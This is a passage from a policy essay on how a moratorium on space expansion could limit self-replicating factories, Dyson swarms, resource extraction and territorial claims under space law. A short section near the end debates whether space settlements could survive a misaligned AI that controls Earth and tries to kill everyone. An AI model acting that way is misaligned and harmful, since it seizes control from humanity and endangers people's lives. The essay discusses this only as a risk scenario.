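| Every new machine must contain a licensed part | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |

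The two factories fall outside most of the tests because neither makes a copy of itself. Lawyers could treat them as a single system if they had the same owner, but two companies in different countries could avoid that rule by dividing the work. Counting all factories that supply each other as one system would prevent this, but it would also cover ordinary trade between a mine, a smelter and a toolmaker.

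A test of full closure would ban only machines that can make all of their own parts and materials. This is the weakest test, because an owner could avoid it by importing one type of screw. Freitas and Merkle point out that under a 100% standard even humans would not count as self-replicators, because our bodies cannot make vitamin C.

A percentage is better, but the figure depends on what the inspectors count. A factory that imported only its chips might be 99.9% closed by mass and 80% closed by type of part. An owner could also lower the figure by importing heavy steel beams that the factory was able to make. The rule would have to measure what a factory could produce, so inspectors would need to examine its tools and design files as well as its deliveries. Even then, the rule would hinder honest projects, because a remote base needs to make its own spare parts, and a workshop that can replace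 every part of a machine can build a second machine.

Keeping machines below full closure might not prevent expansion. Ivliev argues that partial replication, local repair, salvage and a stock of spares would be enough for interstellar settlement. He estimates that if each successful probe produced two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

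A minimum doubling time limits growth itself, so it needs no agreement about what counts as a copy. Freitas and Merkle already list replication time among the properties a designer can specify. Under a moratorium lasting *T* years with a minimum doubling time of *d* years, an industry could grow by a factor of at most

2^(*T* ÷ *d*)

A minimum doubling time of ten years would let an industry grow eightfold during a 30-year moratorium. The rule would prohibit NASA's seed factory, which copies itself in one year, but permit Freitas's slower design. Because it limits the rate of growth and not total size, an owner who landed a million tonnes of machinery on the first day could finish with eight million. Inspectors would also have to measure the capacity of the entire industry, including any parts in storage. Otherwise, an owner could stockpile components for years and assemble them all at once.

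A cap on generations does little by itself to limit the number of machines. If every machine makes two copies, the tenth generation has 1,024 members, but if every machine makes a thousand, the third has a billion. Ellery therefore also considers limiting how many copies each machine can make. A factory that only enlarges itself, as Freitas's seed does at first, never produces a second generation, so a cap on generations would not limit its growth.

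### Making the imported part compulsory

The most promising version would forbid any factory from making one essential part, turning the engineers' problem into a safeguard. The closest existing model is a set of guidelines that the Foresight Institute developed around 2000 for molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of materials and devices atom by atom. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft them, report that the guidelines recommend making replicators depend on an artificial "vitamin" found nowhere in nature. The guidelines also recommend audit trails, built-in termination dates and machines that stop replicating unless they receive a broadcast signal.

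In space, the part might be a control chip from a plant that several governments run together. The number of chips delivered would cap the number of machines, and inspectors could count chips far more easily than they could survey an asteroid. If an owner broke the rules, the governments could also slow its expansion by withholding chips.

Stockpiling chips is the simplest way around this. If chips made up a millionth of a factory's mass, one tonne of them would be enough for a million tonnes of machinery. Stockpiling would lose most of its advantage if the chips expired or needed a new coded signal every month.

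Substitution is harder to prevent, because vacuum tubes and core memory could replace chips in simple controllers, though they would be far too bulky to run a capable AI. On the Moon, the lack of a capable AI on site might not matter much, because computers on Earth could direct the work with a delay of about 1.3 seconds each way. In the asteroid belt the delay is typically 15 to 30 minutes, so a factory would need more intelligence on site, which would make chips harder to replace. Ellery also notes that cutting off central supplies can't control an interstellar probe. A requirement to use centrally supplied parts would therefore have to be combined with a rule on departures.

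If one country made all the chips, it could also ration everyone else's growth while exempting itself, which is the kind of dominance a moratorium should prevent.

### If replicating industry exists on Earth anyway

Freitas and Merkle favour a legal ban on artificial replicators that are not inherently safe, meaning those that could evolve or compete with living things for resources. But they also stress that replication is nothing new. Crops, farm animals and yeast copy themselves, engineered bacteria have produced human insulin since 1982, and US factories can collectively build more factories. A general ban on self-replicating industry would therefore forbid the modern economy. Ellery doubts that people would give up even the new self-replicating machines, because they would be so useful.

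A ban on self-replicating machines could apply only in space. Industry on Earth must compete for land, obey national laws and get rid of its heat, while a replicator in the asteroid belt would be surrounded by unclaimed material. Governments would also be giving up something they don't yet have.

The Foresight guidelines would be too strict for this purpose as written. They prohibit artificial replicators that can replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment, but a lunar factory is meant to work in such an environment. A space rule could keep the safeguards and permit replication at approved sites.

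A rule that applied only in space could still be broken quickly. A company could legally perfect a replicating factory in a desert, then ship a working seed to the Moon. The machinery might need changes for vacuum, dust and low gravity, but most of the research would be finished. Inspectors would have to check cargo before launch, because if they waited for the first copy to appear, the owner would already have a head start.

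The rule also would not limit factories that make only finished goods. Ivliev reports that SpaceX's long-range plans include manufacturing solar panels and radiators on the Moon and using an electromagnetic launcher to send AI satellites into deep space. The stated ambition is to add 500 to 1,000 terawatts of satellites a year. Even at the higher rate, and with satellites that never wore out, reaching 0.1% of the Sun's output would take about 380 million years. This is a good argument for focusing on replication, since steady production would never build a large Dyson swarm within any period a moratorium could cover. But the same factory, without copying itself, would add more power than humanity now uses within its first month.

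## Capping the energy and material anyone may take

To restrict a lunar factory that makes solar satellites but never copies itself, a moratorium would have to limit how much material people may take from space or how much power they may collect there. Supporters of such a limit think mining is dangerous only when done on a large scale, regardless of which machines do it.

In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), the astrophysicist Elvis and the philosopher Milligan defend a cap on how much of the Solar System humanity uses in total. They object only to runaway growth, and no activity in space is close to that yet. NASA's OSIRIS-REx, for example, brought back about 120 grams of the asteroid Bennu, which has a mass of about 73 million tonnes.

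Taking small quantities could still set a precedent. In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to decide fairly soon who has rights over asteroid mining, and think the decision could carry over to much larger claims. In a later Forethought essay, MacAskill therefore recommends norms for small-scale use that would still work well at a large scale. A quantity cap fits that description, since it would not restrict a small miner.

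### How small an asteroid is enough

Suppose that a solar collector weighs 0.1 kilograms per square metre and turns a fifth of the sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun into electricity, or about 270 watts per square metre. Matching humanity's energy use would take

1.9 × 10¹³ ÷ 270 ≈ 7 × 10¹⁰ square metres

of collectors, roughly the area of the Republic of Ireland. They would weigh 7 million tonnes. An asteroid with twice the density of water contains that much material if it is 190 metres across.

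| Electricity to match | Area of collectors | Mass of collectors | Width of an asteroid with that mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's energy use | 70,000 km² | 7 million tonnes | 190 metres |
| All sunlight striking Earth | 640 million km² | 64 billion tonnes | 4 kilometres |
| 0.1% of the Sun's output | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ km² | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ tonnes | 510 kilometres |

These assumptions are generous. Every gram of the asteroid would have to become collectors, and the collectors would have to produce 2,700 watts per kilogram, when solar arrays on present spacecraft produce very roughly 100. But an asteroid's mass grows with the cube of its width, so even large errors change the required width only modestly. With arrays as heavy as today's, it rises from 190 metres to 570. If, in addition, only a tenth of the rock were usable, it would be about 1.2 kilometres, and hundreds of near-Earth asteroids are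 bigger than that.

"Asteroid mining" and "Dyson swarm" are therefore overlapping categories. A company that mined Bennu to make solar panels for its own refinery would be doing both. On the lighter assumptions about panel mass, Bennu holds enough material for panels that would supply ten times the energy humanity uses. A law that allowed mining but prohibited swarms would need a numerical threshold to separate them.

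### Limits by type and by region

One of MacAskill's options is to limit particular types of resource. A treaty might let miners take water, which they could drink or split into rocket fuel, while restricting the metals and silicon that go into collectors. But these are also ordinary building materials. Iron and silicon are among the most common elements in rocky asteroids, and a base needs metal to repair its machines. Limiting a scarce ingredient that every collector would need would be more selective, but nobody knows whether mature collectors will have such an ingredient.

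The regional limits he suggests would have to restrict where the collectors fly, because their material could come from anywhere. Suppose a treaty allowed collectors only inside geostationary orbit, the ring about 42,000 kilometres from Earth's centre where many communications satellites sit. Inspectors could reach them fairly easily, and today's satellite companies could carry on as before. But a disc as wide as that orbit intercepts 44 times as much sunlight as Earth does. Crowding would keep the practical maximum far lower, but an owner could still grow to many times the size of today's world economy without leaving the permitted region.

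### Rules that wait for a trigger

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest "if-then" rules that governments could agree now. One of their examples is a restriction that would begin when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. The other would begin with an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development.

An if-then rule, under which the cap applies only once a set condition is met, has a political advantage because governments can sign it while they are still unsure who will lead. In discussing agreements to share power after superintelligence, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once a country has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

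The same paper suggests a possible marker for the start of an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI has automated 50% of the labour of machine learning researchers. This would probably come before a boom in space industry, because AI would still have to design robots and people would have to help build the early ones. But the companies being judged would hold most of the evidence about whether AI had reached that point. Labour could also be measured by researchers' working hours, tasks or useful results, and these measures could reach 50% on very different dates. A government whose companies were ahead would have a strong incentive to choose the latest date.

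The 1% trigger looks easier to check, because several organisations already publish the size of the space economy, but the result depends almost entirely on which activities count as part of it. The Space Foundation's *The State of the Global Space Economy* (2026) puts the space economy at $686 billion in 2025. That was already 0.58% of world output, which was about $118 trillion according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, and more than halfway to the trigger.

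| What counts as the space economy | Value in 2025 | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| All commercial revenue and government budgets | $686 billion | 0.58% |
| Commercial satellites and uncrewed launches | $16.6 billion | 0.014% |
| Commercial lunar services and servicing in orbit | $0.67 billion | 0.0006% |
| Goods made from material mined off Earth | Close to zero | Close to zero |

More than half of the $686 billion comes from satellite-navigation devices and services, such as the maps on a phone. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) similarly attributes 77% of a €490 billion market for satellite services and related products to navigation. Higher smartwatch sales could therefore bring the trigger closer even if nobody mined anything.

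Even organisations that include services on Earth disagree about the size of the space economy. The Satellite Industry Association's total, reported in Ex Terra JSC's *Record Launches and Broadband Growth Propel Global Space Economy to $429 Billion* (2026), would be 0.36% of world output, while the consultancy Novaspace's *Global Space Economy Reaches $626 Billion, Marking a New Phase of Growth* (2026) implies 0.53%.

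These totals also mix two kinds of measurement. World output counts only the value each business adds, whereas revenue can count the same component several times as it passes between companies. The OECD's *The Space Economy at a Glance 2026* (2026) reports that the US space sector had a gross output of $241 billion in 2023 but added only $143 billion to GDP. If that ratio held worldwide, the Space Foundation's total would fall to about 0.34% of world output.

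The trigger date is just as uncertain. IMF projections imply that world output will grow by about 5% a year in current dollars until 2031. Novaspace expects the space economy to grow by 5.5% a year. If both rates continued, the space economy would take more than a century to reach 1% of world output. If it grew by 9.8% a year, its average rate over the past five years according to the Space Foundation, it would reach 1% around 2037.

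Annual statistics would also arrive too late if growth became very fast. The Space Foundation published its 2025 figures in July 2026. If an industry had crossed the threshold in January 2025 and kept doubling every month, it would have grown about 260,000-fold by then.

A physical trigger would avoid the accounting problems. For example, the limit could take effect when collectors in space produce 190 gigawatts, 1% of the power humanity uses. On the earlier assumptions, that would take 70,000 tonnes of collectors, and a 40-metre asteroid could supply the material. If that output doubled every month, it would match all of humanity's power use less than seven months later. Governments would therefore need to have inspectors and penalties ready before the trigger was reached.

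### Using one eighth of the solar system

Elvis and Milligan propose that, while economic growth remains exponential, humanity should use at most one eighth of the solar system's exploitable material and leave the rest as wilderness. People could visit and study the wilderness but not exploit it. The exploitable total excludes the Sun, and perhaps also Jupiter, whose gravity may make its material too hard to extract.

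Elvis and Milligan chose a limit of one eighth because people are bad at noticing exponential growth until it is nearly too late. If use keeps doubling, it goes from an eighth to a quarter, then a half, then everything, so the limit leaves three doublings in which to move to an economy that needs no new material. They considered stricter limits of a sixteenth or a thirty-second, but a small error in the growth rate would produce a large error in a forecast that far ahead, and people might dismiss the warning as a false alarm. They want governments to adopt the principle early, before companies have an interest in opposing it.

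"How much of the Solar System should we leave as wilderness?" bases its growth rate on iron. World production rose from about half a million tons around 1800 to half a billion in 1994, which is ten doublings of about 20 years each, or 3.5% growth a year. The paper estimates that at this rate humanity would reach one eighth of the Solar System's exploitable material after 400 years and use up the rest in another 60.

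The 400 years assume that space mining begins on the scale of iron mining on Earth. Elvis and Milligan estimate that the asteroid belt contains about 10¹⁸ tonnes of iron. Starting from the 2.2 billion tonnes of iron ore that miners produced in 2016, and treating ore as if it were pure iron, 3.5% growth would use up one eighth of this in about 420 years. Starting from 1,000 tonnes a year would roughly double the wait. (The paper gives the belt's mass as half a percent of Earth's, which is ten times too high, but the tonnage in its calculation is about right.)

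The warning time depends only on the doubling time and the fraction at which people stop. If they stop at a fraction *f* and use doubles every *d* years, they have

*d* × log₂(1 ÷ *f*)

years left. For one eighth, this is three times *d*. A 20-year doubling time gives 60 years, a one-year doubling time gives three years, and a one-month doubling time gives three months. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that industrial output could come to double every few years or even months, so the shorter warnings are the relevant ones for a moratorium.

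A smaller fraction would not help much. To get five years' warning at a one-month doubling time, people would have to stop 60 doublings early, at about one part in 10¹⁸, or less than three tonnes of the whole asteroid belt. Finding more material would not help much either. Elvis and Milligan estimate that the Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt. This would add only about 60 years at their growth rate, and little more than three months at a one-month doubling time.

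The one-eighth principle is meant to stop humanity from running out of material, and it does not limit how much of the permitted eighth one country may take. A single owner who turned an eighth of the asteroid belt into the collectors described above would produce about 10²⁴ watts, some 50 billion times humanity's energy use. To prevent dominance, a cap would have to apply to each actor and be vastly lower.

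Elvis and Milligan would let people set the principle aside if there were a reliable way to stop exponential growth at will, and a working moratorium would provide one.

### Mass, power, growth or share

Any cap also needs a unit. Elvis and Milligan call this the measurement problem and discuss mass, volume, surface area and number of objects. A cap under a moratorium on unilateral expansion could also use captured power, growth rate or each actor's share.

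| Cap on | How an owner could get round it | Harmless project it could block |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Make thinner collectors, or move them closer to the Sun | A habitat with heavy radiation shielding |
| Captured power | Switch to nuclear reactors, or keep finished collectors folded until the ban expires | A solar power station serving many countries |
| Growth rate | Build as much as possible before the cap begins | A newcomer trying to catch up |
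| One actor's share | Divide ownership, or grow in step with a rival | Almost anything by the first company to try it |

A cap on **mass** suits mining, because inspectors can estimate how much rock a company has removed. But mass is a poor measure of power. At a third of Earth's distance from the Sun, the same tonnage of solar collectors could produce up to nine times as much electricity if they could withstand the heat. A mass cap would also restrict the wrong projects. The Stanford torus, a 1975 design for a rotating habitat, would have needed about 10 million tonnes of material, mostly shielding, to house 10,000 people. Collectors that matched humanity's entire energy use would need less material than that.

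Elvis and Milligan would measure the limit by mass for most asteroids and by surface area for planets and large moons. They would also let people exceed one eighth in one place if they took less from a comparable one, and perhaps count each tonne from Ceres, the largest asteroid, as two. They expect some manipulation. Miners of helium-3, for example, which lies near the surface, would press for a limit by mass because it would let them strip a wide area while using very little of the total. They also cite carbon trading, in which some companies produced greenhouse gases to trade them off against emissions elsewhere. They accept such flaws because they want only an approximate warning. The flaws would matter more in a moratorium, since an owner could promise to leave distant comets alone in exchange for more of the asteroids it could reach.

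A cap on **captured power** would track the danger most closely, because a large industry needs energy whatever it makes. To close the gaps in the table, it would have to cover all generating capacity in space, including reactors and collectors not yet switched on. Telescopes could provide a partial check on what owners declared, since an industry eventually turns nearly all its power into heat, which radiates as infrared light. But a power cap would not stop owners from getting more out of each watt, for example by designing better computer chips.

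A limit on the growth rate, such as a minimum doubling time, preserves any existing lead. If nobody may double in less than ten years, a country that starts with ten times its rival's capacity can stay ten times ahead. For industry on Earth, MacAskill suggests another kind of limit, where countries agree to build only a certain number of chips or power stations each year. In space, the equivalent might be 10 gigawatts of new capacity a year for each country. A country that started ten years late would have half the leader's capacity after ten years of building and three quarters after thirty, so the leader would stay ahead but its proportional lead would shrink.

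A cap on **one actor's share** addresses dominance most directly, but it would restrict companies that threaten nobody. According to the OECD, a single operator already has about 60% of all active satellites. The Space Foundation found that SpaceX's Starlink satellites made up 78.6% of the commercial spacecraft launched in 2025. The first company in a new industry, such as asteroid manufacturing, would start with a 100% share. The cap could also fail to limit growth, because two large owners could stay at 50% each while both outgrew everyone on Earth.

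A share cap would therefore work better if it exempted small industries. A cap that applied only to owners with more than 190 gigawatts in space would not affect any present company, since today's roughly 15,000 satellites would collect just 0.3 gigawatts in total at 20 kilowatts each. SpaceX has filed plans for up to a million orbital data-centre satellites, which would also stay under the threshold if they averaged 100 kilowatts each. But the lunar factory in SpaceX's long-range plans would add 500 terawatts of satellites a year, enough to pass the threshold in less than four hours.

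## Allowing industry but forbidding exclusive claims

Another approach is to limit owners by what they leave for everyone else, rather than by how much they have. Anyone could mine, settle or collect sunlight in space, on any scale, provided that nobody else was shut out. The classic version of this idea comes from the philosopher John Locke, who argued in 1689 that people may take land from the common stock if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. The rule would forbid appropriation, which means taking exclusive ownership or control of a place or resource by legal claim, use or occupation.

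This line has a practical advantage over the others because governments have already accepted its main principle. In 2023, Haqq-Misra counted 115 parties to the Outer Space Treaty, including every country able to launch spacecraft.

### What the treaty requires

Article I makes outer space free for all countries to explore and use "without discrimination of any kind", and gives them free access to all areas of celestial bodies. It also requires them to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries. Haqq-Misra reports that legal scholars don't generally read this as a duty to share profits or technology, so Article I requires less than the Moon Agreement.

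Article II forbids countries from appropriating any part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by "use or occupation", or by any other means. A country therefore gains no title to a crater by landing there first or staying for a century.

Article VI mostly stops companies from relying on the word "national" to do what governments can't. It makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space, and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of them. A government that licensed a company to fence off a crater would have to answer for it. Haqq-Misra doubts that governments could continuously supervise a distant settlement, especially if the company running it had better technology than they did.

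Article IX requires countries to act with "due regard" to each other's interests. A government that has reason to think its plans could harmfully interfere with another country's activities must consult that country before going ahead. A government that expects interference can also ask for consultations. But neither has to wait for the other's agreement, and the treaty doesn't define "due regard" or "harmful interference". Because the duty to consult protects activities, a country that already has a base can invoke it more easily than one that hopes to build one later.

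The treaty's drafters were thinking mostly about places where people could land. MacAskill observes in his Forethought essay that everything except the Moon is an afterthought in the recurring phrase "the Moon and other celestial bodies". The right of access to "all areas" and the Article XII right to visit other countries' installations apply only on celestial bodies, so neither covers a solar collector in its own orbit around the Sun.

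### Whether miners own what they extract

The US Space Resource Exploration and Utilization Act of 2015 entitles American citizens and companies to own, use and sell any space resource they obtain, subject to the country's international obligations. Congress added that the United States was not claiming sovereignty or exclusive rights over any celestial body. Under this law, a company that extracted ice from a crater would own the ice but not the crater.

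Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws, according to *The Geopolitical Economy of Space Resources* (Rowan, 2025). *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking* (Israel) presents the American act as important less for its content than as a sign of a change in who makes space law and how.

The best argument for ownership starts from the treaty's freedom to use space. People can't use water or metal without taking it, so a freedom of use that excluded taking would mean little. Similarly, no country may own the high seas, but a fishing crew owns its catch. The United States and the Soviet Union also behaved as if they owned the lunar material they brought home. Both kept it, and a few of the Soviet grains were sold at auction in 1993.

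A group of experts and officials in The Hague took this position in 2019. Their proposed "Building Blocks" for an international framework treat extraction as lawful if it respects Article II. *Space Resources*, from the International Institute of Space Law (IISL), calls this a fair balance and adds that bringing all the water, oxygen and fuel for a permanent human presence from Earth would be too expensive.

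Rowan makes the best argument against this approach. He argues that mining companies need investors, who need secure property rights, which only a state can recognise and enforce. He concludes that private claims to space resources are territorial claims "by other means", and points to the colonial empires, where private resource-taking and state control advanced together. His argument is a good reason to expect mining to create pressure for territorial control, but it is less convincing as a reading of Article II, because states also enforce a fishing crew's ownership of its catch without acquiring the sea.

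The fishing parallel is also imperfect, because ore, unlike fish, doesn't replenish itself. Deep-seabed minerals are a closer match, and the law on them is much stricter. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, nobody can acquire rights to them except through the International Seabed Authority. The United States has never joined that convention.

Governments disagree about whether national mining laws are compatible with Article II. At the UN space committee in 2025, some countries called the laws incompatible and others defended them, according to the National Space Society (NSS, 2025), a group that promotes space settlement. *Space Mining in Practice*, from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), describes the legality of space mining as highly controversial among experts too. The case for owning mined material is strongest when a miner takes a small quantity and everyone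 else can still use the same deposit. It weakens as the miner gets closer to using up the deposit, because owning all the material gives the miner nearly all the benefits of owning the place.

### Safety zones and the UN negotiations

The Artemis Accords are non-binding principles for space exploration that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). The principles apply only to governments' civil activities, not to companies or national security, according to *Latvia and Jordan Join Artemis Accords* (2026).

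On mining, the signatories affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The word "inherently" leaves open the possibility that some extraction does.

The Accords also provide for safety zones. A country can announce an area around its operations where others' activities might cause harmful interference, such as rocket exhaust blasting dust at its equipment. Other signatories should then coordinate with it before entering. The zone should be sized to fit the operation, end when the operation ends, and respect free access.

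A safety zone is not property. But an ice mine might run for decades, and throughout that time its operator could ask others to coordinate before approaching, while owning everything it extracted. The more often the operator let others in, the less this would resemble owning the deposit.

Countries are negotiating broader principles in a working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. The group reports to the committee's Legal Subcommittee, which has 110 member countries, according to Bond University's *Report by the Chair to the Legal Subcommittee at its 65th Session* (2026). The group is scheduled to produce a final text in 2027, according to *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* from the UN's space office, UNOOSA. The committee must agree to the text by consensus, and the General Assembly may then adopt it.

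The negotiators have not reached that point. In September 2026 the group's chair, Steven Freeland, published a consolidated draft of the principles, which would not be binding. On 24 September the group held the first of six meetings planned before the subcommittee's session in April 2027. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) reports that the chair had selected, combined or removed earlier alternatives, but that countries could still revise the result.

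The main disagreements appear in an earlier version, Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (July 2025), which put several provisions in a separate part because countries had no common understanding of them. These included the Accords' position on extraction, temporary safety zones, and a duty to avoid depleting a site or destroying a celestial body. In October 2025, Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* still listed the extraction clause as unsettled.

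Two other passages in the July draft matter more for a moratorium. One would require due regard for countries that can't yet conduct space resource activities but may want to later, which would help latecomers more clearly than Article IX does. The other would define space resources to exclude satellite orbits and solar energy. That exclusion was in square brackets, which mark wording that countries had not agreed on. If countries kept it, the principles would apply to a mine that supplied a Dyson swarm but not to the light the swarm collected or the orbits it filled.

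### When use leaves too little for others

Suppose a company mines the whole of a 190-metre asteroid, which under the earlier assumptions would provide enough material for collectors to match humanity's energy use. If taking one tonne is not appropriation, it is hard to say which later tonne would be. Yet by the end the asteroid no longer exists, so nobody can have free access to its areas. The July draft would also have countries restore mined areas to their original condition as far as practicable, but restoring this asteroid would be impossible.

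Prohibiting the destruction of celestial bodies would settle the matter, but it would target the wrong thing, because a competitor would lose little if one asteroid disappeared. NASA estimates that there are about 25,000 near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across. Some lawyers have also suggested that an asteroid small enough to move shouldn't count as a celestial body, and the treaty doesn't define the term.

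Scarcity is a better guide than destruction. Near the Moon's poles, a few high ridges receive sunlight for most of the year, which makes them the best places there for solar power. They are also close to the permanently dark craters where ice can survive. In a 2016 paper with Alanna Krolikowski, Elvis and Milligan estimated that these "peaks of eternal light" cover only about one square kilometre. They imagined a country placing a solar telescope on one peak. The telescope would work only if nobody disturbed it, so other countries, which have a duty to avoid interference, would have to stay away. The country would in practice control the peak without claiming it or mining anything.

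A safety zone with a radius of one kilometre would cover about three square kilometres, three times the combined area of the peaks. The peaks are scattered, so one zone could not cover them all, but a few zones might cover the best peaks.

*Res Lunar* (2020), a set of policy recommendations for lunar resources, suggests a register of scarce places and materials that countries may not want to manage on a "first come first served" basis. Its examples include these peaks and the Moon's one region shielded from Earth's radio noise. Water ice could also be listed until surveyors had confidently identified more than an agreed amount. This would leave most of the Moon open and focus negotiation on the sites likely to be disputed.

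The register would need separate entries for each world, and sometimes for each region. Mars has far more ice than the Moon, including two large polar caps, so nobody could easily monopolise all its ice. But a settlement would probably want shallow ice in a warm, sunny area, and one owner might occupy the few best sites even if plenty of ice remained near the poles.

### A Dyson swarm without a territorial claim

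The owner of a Dyson swarm would not need to own any part of space. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, it would still own the machines it launched, and it could sell their electricity without claiming the light or the orbits they use.

Satellites have held positions in geostationary orbit for decades, and governments have not generally treated that as appropriation. This makes it hard to argue that a fleet permanently filling a region occupies it in violation of Article II, even though the article covers empty space as well as celestial bodies. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, coordinates geostationary positions and their radio frequencies. Most go to whoever applies first, although it also reserves some capacity for every country.

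A swarm could still deny others much more room than its collectors fill. NASA considers moving the International Space Station when it expects debris to enter a box around it that is about 50 kilometres long, 50 wide and 4 deep. Suppose that every one-square-kilometre collector had a similar box, with its large face towards the Sun. The boxes would cover a complete sphere around the Sun once the collectors themselves covered

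1 ÷ (50 × 50) = 0.04%

of it. The owner would then have about 1.5 × 10²³ watts, some 8 billion times humanity's energy use, and could object to any newcomer at that distance from the Sun. Article IX might even support the objection, because the newcomer would be the one threatening to interfere with an existing activity.

But each box is only 4 kilometres deep. The newcomer could orbit ten kilometres closer to the Sun or farther out, and would have tens of millions of kilometres to choose from, although the inner fleet would shade the outer one. The first owner would also have left 99.96% of the Sun's light uncaptured. Material would not run short either, since on the lighter assumptions about panel mass, a swarm that captured 0.1% of the Sun's output would use about 6% of the asteroid belt's mass.

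That owner would easily meet Locke's condition while having 20 billion times the energy that humanity uses. The main weakness of drawing the line at exclusion is that an owner could outgrow everyone on Earth long before it left them short of light, room or rock, because Earth is so small compared with the Sun.

Dividing the Sun's output fairly would not solve the problem. If 195 countries had equal shares, each could collect about 100 billion times humanity's present energy use. If only one country were able to use its share, it could therefore become enormously more powerful than the rest without exceeding that share.

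### Requiring consent above a threshold

MacAskill's option of multilateral approval could fix part of this. Owners would need other countries' consent only to exclude others beyond a set level. For example, anyone could take up to 1% of a resource after giving notice, but would need consent to take more. Inspectors would have to count both the material an owner had used and everything else it denied to others, including its safety zones and the gaps around its collectors.

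The threshold would depend on how the treaty grouped resources. The Moon has far less than 1% of the solar system's ice, so a single owner could take every lunar deposit without asking permission. For sunlight, 1% would allow about 200 billion times humanity's energy use. To prevent dominance, the energy threshold would have to be closer to the 190 gigawatts considered earlier, about one part in 2 × 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. An owner at that level would not be shutting anyone out in any ordinary sense, so the rule would become a cap on power, with a procedure for exceeding it.

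The usual objection to consent is that it gives every country a veto. If 110 countries each had a 99% chance of accepting a project, and decided independently, the chance that all of them accepted would be

0.99¹¹⁰ ≈ 33%

If each country were 95% likely to agree, the chance of consensus would be about 0.4%. Real countries bargain and follow their allies, so these figures probably make agreement look too hard. But the UN committee's record is not encouraging. In 2024 its Legal Subcommittee could not reach consensus even on a substantive report of its own session, according to UNOOSA's circular *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2024). In April 2026 the United States, whose companies a consent rule would affect most, argued that space needs no further binding agreements, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space*.

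In Open Lunar's *Inside COPUOS*, Hasan Abbas, a member of Pakistan's delegation to the committee, defends consensus on the grounds that it produces lasting outcomes. This is plausible for principles that rely on countries to comply voluntarily for decades. Consensus is less helpful for individual projects, where one country could demand payment for its consent or block a power station that would serve many others because a rival was building it.

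Consent need not be unanimous. The table compares the treaty's present rule with three forms of approval. For example, Intelsat's early agreements gave the United States 61% of the votes, but important decisions needed a total at least 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's share.

| Rule | Who can stop a project | What happens if countries can't agree |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation, as in Article IX | Nobody | The project goes ahead |
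| Consensus | Any one country | The project waits |
| Seabed Authority, after its expert commission recommends approval | Two-thirds of its governing council | The project goes ahead |
| Intelsat's early voting rule | The United States, or other members with just over a quarter of all votes | The project waits |

The last column matters most for a moratorium. If the rules require only consultation, an actor with a temporary lead benefits from delay because it can keep building while the others argue. If they require consensus, delay preserves the existing balance, which is the purpose of a temporary ban. A veto is therefore easier to defend during a moratorium with an expiry date than as a permanent part of governing the solar system.

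Intelsat's rule looks like a compromise, since the largest member could neither act alone nor be outvoted by everyone else. But the United States needed only a few partners to win a vote. Under a similar rule, a leading country and its close allies could approve their own expansion over the objections of every rival. Requiring the consent of at least one major rival would prevent that, but it would also give those rivals a veto if they acted together.

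## Leaving expansion unrestricted, and the cost of each limit

Many advocates of space settlement would reject a moratorium wherever the line was drawn. They think expansion could save humanity from extinction and make it much richer, and that a ban would mainly hold back the countries that obeyed it. A moratorium would delay some of the benefits they describe and prevent others.

### Settlement as insurance

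A single disaster can wipe out a species that lives on one planet. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, sets out the argument for settling space to reduce this risk. A catastrophe causes extinction only if it reaches every group of people. Settlements in space would be partly independent, so a disaster in one need not cause a disaster in another, and a catastrophe would be much less likely to reach everyone. Carl Sagan, Elon Musk and the astronomer Milan Ćirković have made similar arguments.

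In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad replies that space settlement protects well against natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but not against the man-made ones that worry people most. He cites Ord's estimates, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six and the chance of a natural one at one in 10,000. Removing every natural risk would lower the total from 16.67% to 16.66%. Much of the rest comes from misaligned AI and engineered pandemics, and Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists could hold out against an AI that already controlled Earth.

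Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, argues that a hostile AI would spread between worlds as information, which needs somebody to receive it. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons and cut off contact, perhaps using a superintelligent AI of their own to block messages. Only a few such settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. A commenter on his post objects that an AI trying to kill everyone could send a weapon instead of a message, and that a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in only about ten years. Rendall thinks that distance would favour the defenders and that few attackers would have a motive to pursue isolated settlers.

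Rendall's hermits would have to make everything they used, and settlements that can do this are a long way off. Gottlieb cites an estimate that a Martian colony would need at least a century before it could feed a million people. Thorstad is therefore probably right about this century, while Rendall may be right about later ones.

Gottlieb points out that the insurance argument doesn't require people to start now, since better technology could make settlement easier and cheaper. Skran (2024) draws the opposite conclusion in *Critique of “A City on Mars” and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement*, published in the National Space Society's journal. He argues that nobody knows how long civilisation will remain able to settle space, and that war, disease or a turn against economic growth could end that ability. Hurrying won't help if this happens very soon and isn't necessary if it takes a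 very long time, but in every case in between, only people who hurry will succeed.

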